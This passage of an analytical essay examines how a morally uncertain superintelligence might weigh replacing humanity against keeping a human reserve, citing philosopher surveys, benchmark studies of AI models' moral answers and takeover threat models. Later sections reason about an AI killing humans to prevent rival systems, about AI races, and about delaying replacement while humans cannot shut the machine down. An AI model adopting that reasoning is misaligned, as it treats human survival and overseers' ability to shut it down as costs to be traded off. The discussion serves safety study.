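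But the proportion of philosophers who hold a view is not anyone's credence in it. A philosopher who leans towards consequentialism might be 51 per cent confident in it or 99 per cent. Philosophers' answers to particular cases also don't follow directly from their general views. Only 22 per cent thought one should push a man off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley, while 56 per cent thought one shouldn't.

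Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers who mostly publish in English and included no questions from non-Western traditions. They think surveys could offer guidance if philosophy tends to converge on the truth, but they consider it unclear whether it does, and they don't claim their results provide such guidance.

A survey could still set a machine's initial credences, and Ecoffet and Lehman mention surveying relevant stakeholders as one way to do this. The choice of stakeholders would matter a great deal. About half the delegates in Rethink Priorities' model of effective altruism were utilitarians but not negative utilitarians. If the machine gave the total view 50 per cent credence on that basis and kept its other credences in the same proportions to one another, My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and pairwise majority voting would all choose REPLACE, even with RESERVE available.

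### How today's AI models answer

Current AI models have no common moral outlook, which weakens the case for using them instead of philosophers to guide a superintelligence. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested models from most major developers with questions based on Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which groups people's moral concerns into a few broad types. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable.

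The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a test of AI models on 100 ethical dilemmas, such as a sales manager demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would break a deontological principle. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answers most when the testers told it to use deontological or consequentialist reasoning.

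*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), an informal test, asked ten models where they would give money and which jobs were morally best. Their answers were typical of effective altruism. But that could reflect familiarity with charity advice, and someone can give effectively without believing that happy digital minds should replace people.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found that small changes in wording can also produce very different answers from four OpenAI models. GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 14 per cent of the time when he named the trolley problem and asked whether he should pull the lever, but 99 per cent of the time when he asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. On the footbridge dilemma, o3-mini endorsed pushing 2 per cent of the time when he only named the problem and 71 per cent when he described it.

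GPT-4o's answers even changed when the wording stayed the same. Its rate of utilitarian answers to the original trolley question fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days. Himmelreich suspects that a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model caused the drop. He attributes GPT-4o's low rate mainly to refusals and indecision, not to a belief in deontology. He also warns that saying a model has ethical commitments assumes its answers are stable.

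In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) surveyed eight models on broader beliefs, using 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, morality and the purpose of life. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care changed the models' support for more than half of the positions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

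These tests measure what models say or do in particular situations, not how much credence they have in each theory. A superintelligence would probably be trained differently, and it might find arguments that no philosopher or current model has considered. So neither kind of evidence rules out a superintelligence having a credence of 5 per cent or 95 per cent in the total view.

A superintelligence's confidence in a moral theory could matter as much as which theory it favours, because it would hedge less as its doubt shrank. *MORU*, a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, found that models were generally good at minimising harm and respecting human autonomy, but that even those with the highest overall scores were weak on intellectual humility. A superintelligence with the same weakness might become certain of a theory long before the arguments justified it.

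### When a reserve would be cheap and safe

Keeping people alive could take very little energy. On the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* estimates that a person needs about 100 watts to live, or about 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. But a machine that collected most of the Sun's energy would leave Earth dark and cold unless it deliberately let some sunlight through.

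Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that leaving a gap for Earth in a shell of solar collectors would sacrifice about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion, which Arnault wouldn't give just because he could afford it. A morally uncertain machine has a better reason to leave the gap, since killing people is a grave wrong under some of the theories it takes seriously. If it never left the solar system, and all the theories had equal scales, a doubt of about one in 1.2 billion would be enough to justify leaving the gap.

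Besides using energy, keeping humans alive could put the AI at risk. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence, and that killing them would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* replies that an AI with a large enough advantage could contain any danger from humans with infrastructure that used only a fraction of the resources set aside for them. Both could be right at different times, because people would pose a greater threat to a machine that had only just overtaken humanity than to one that had already spread beyond the solar system.

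Competition could also force an AI to give up more to keep a reserve. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers an industrial race among several AIs that can't coordinate, where any AI that tried to keep humans alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. Impatience could increase the sacrifice too, because even a short delay would matter to an AI that cared mainly about the near future. If sparing people meant losing 20 per cent of the value possible on the total view, REPLACE would have the highest expected choiceworthiness once the machine's credence in that view passed about 73 per cent, or once that view's scale was about 3.5 times the others'.

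A reserve would also need protection after the race ended. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply until natural resources ran short, and that competition could push wages below what humans need to survive. Because the digital population would keep growing, its demand for help could never be satisfied. People who depended on wages or annual aid would be much less secure than people who owned enough land and energy to live on.

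If a reserve would take up too much of the machine's resources at first, the machine might still compromise by leaving humanity in control until it had enough resources elsewhere that a reserve would use only a small share. On the total view, this would be almost as good as RESERVE if the delay lost little value and people didn't use the time to build a rival or shut the machine down. But if competitors were ready to take the resources first, waiting could lose nearly everything of value on that view, and the machine would again have to choose between REPLACE and LEAVE.
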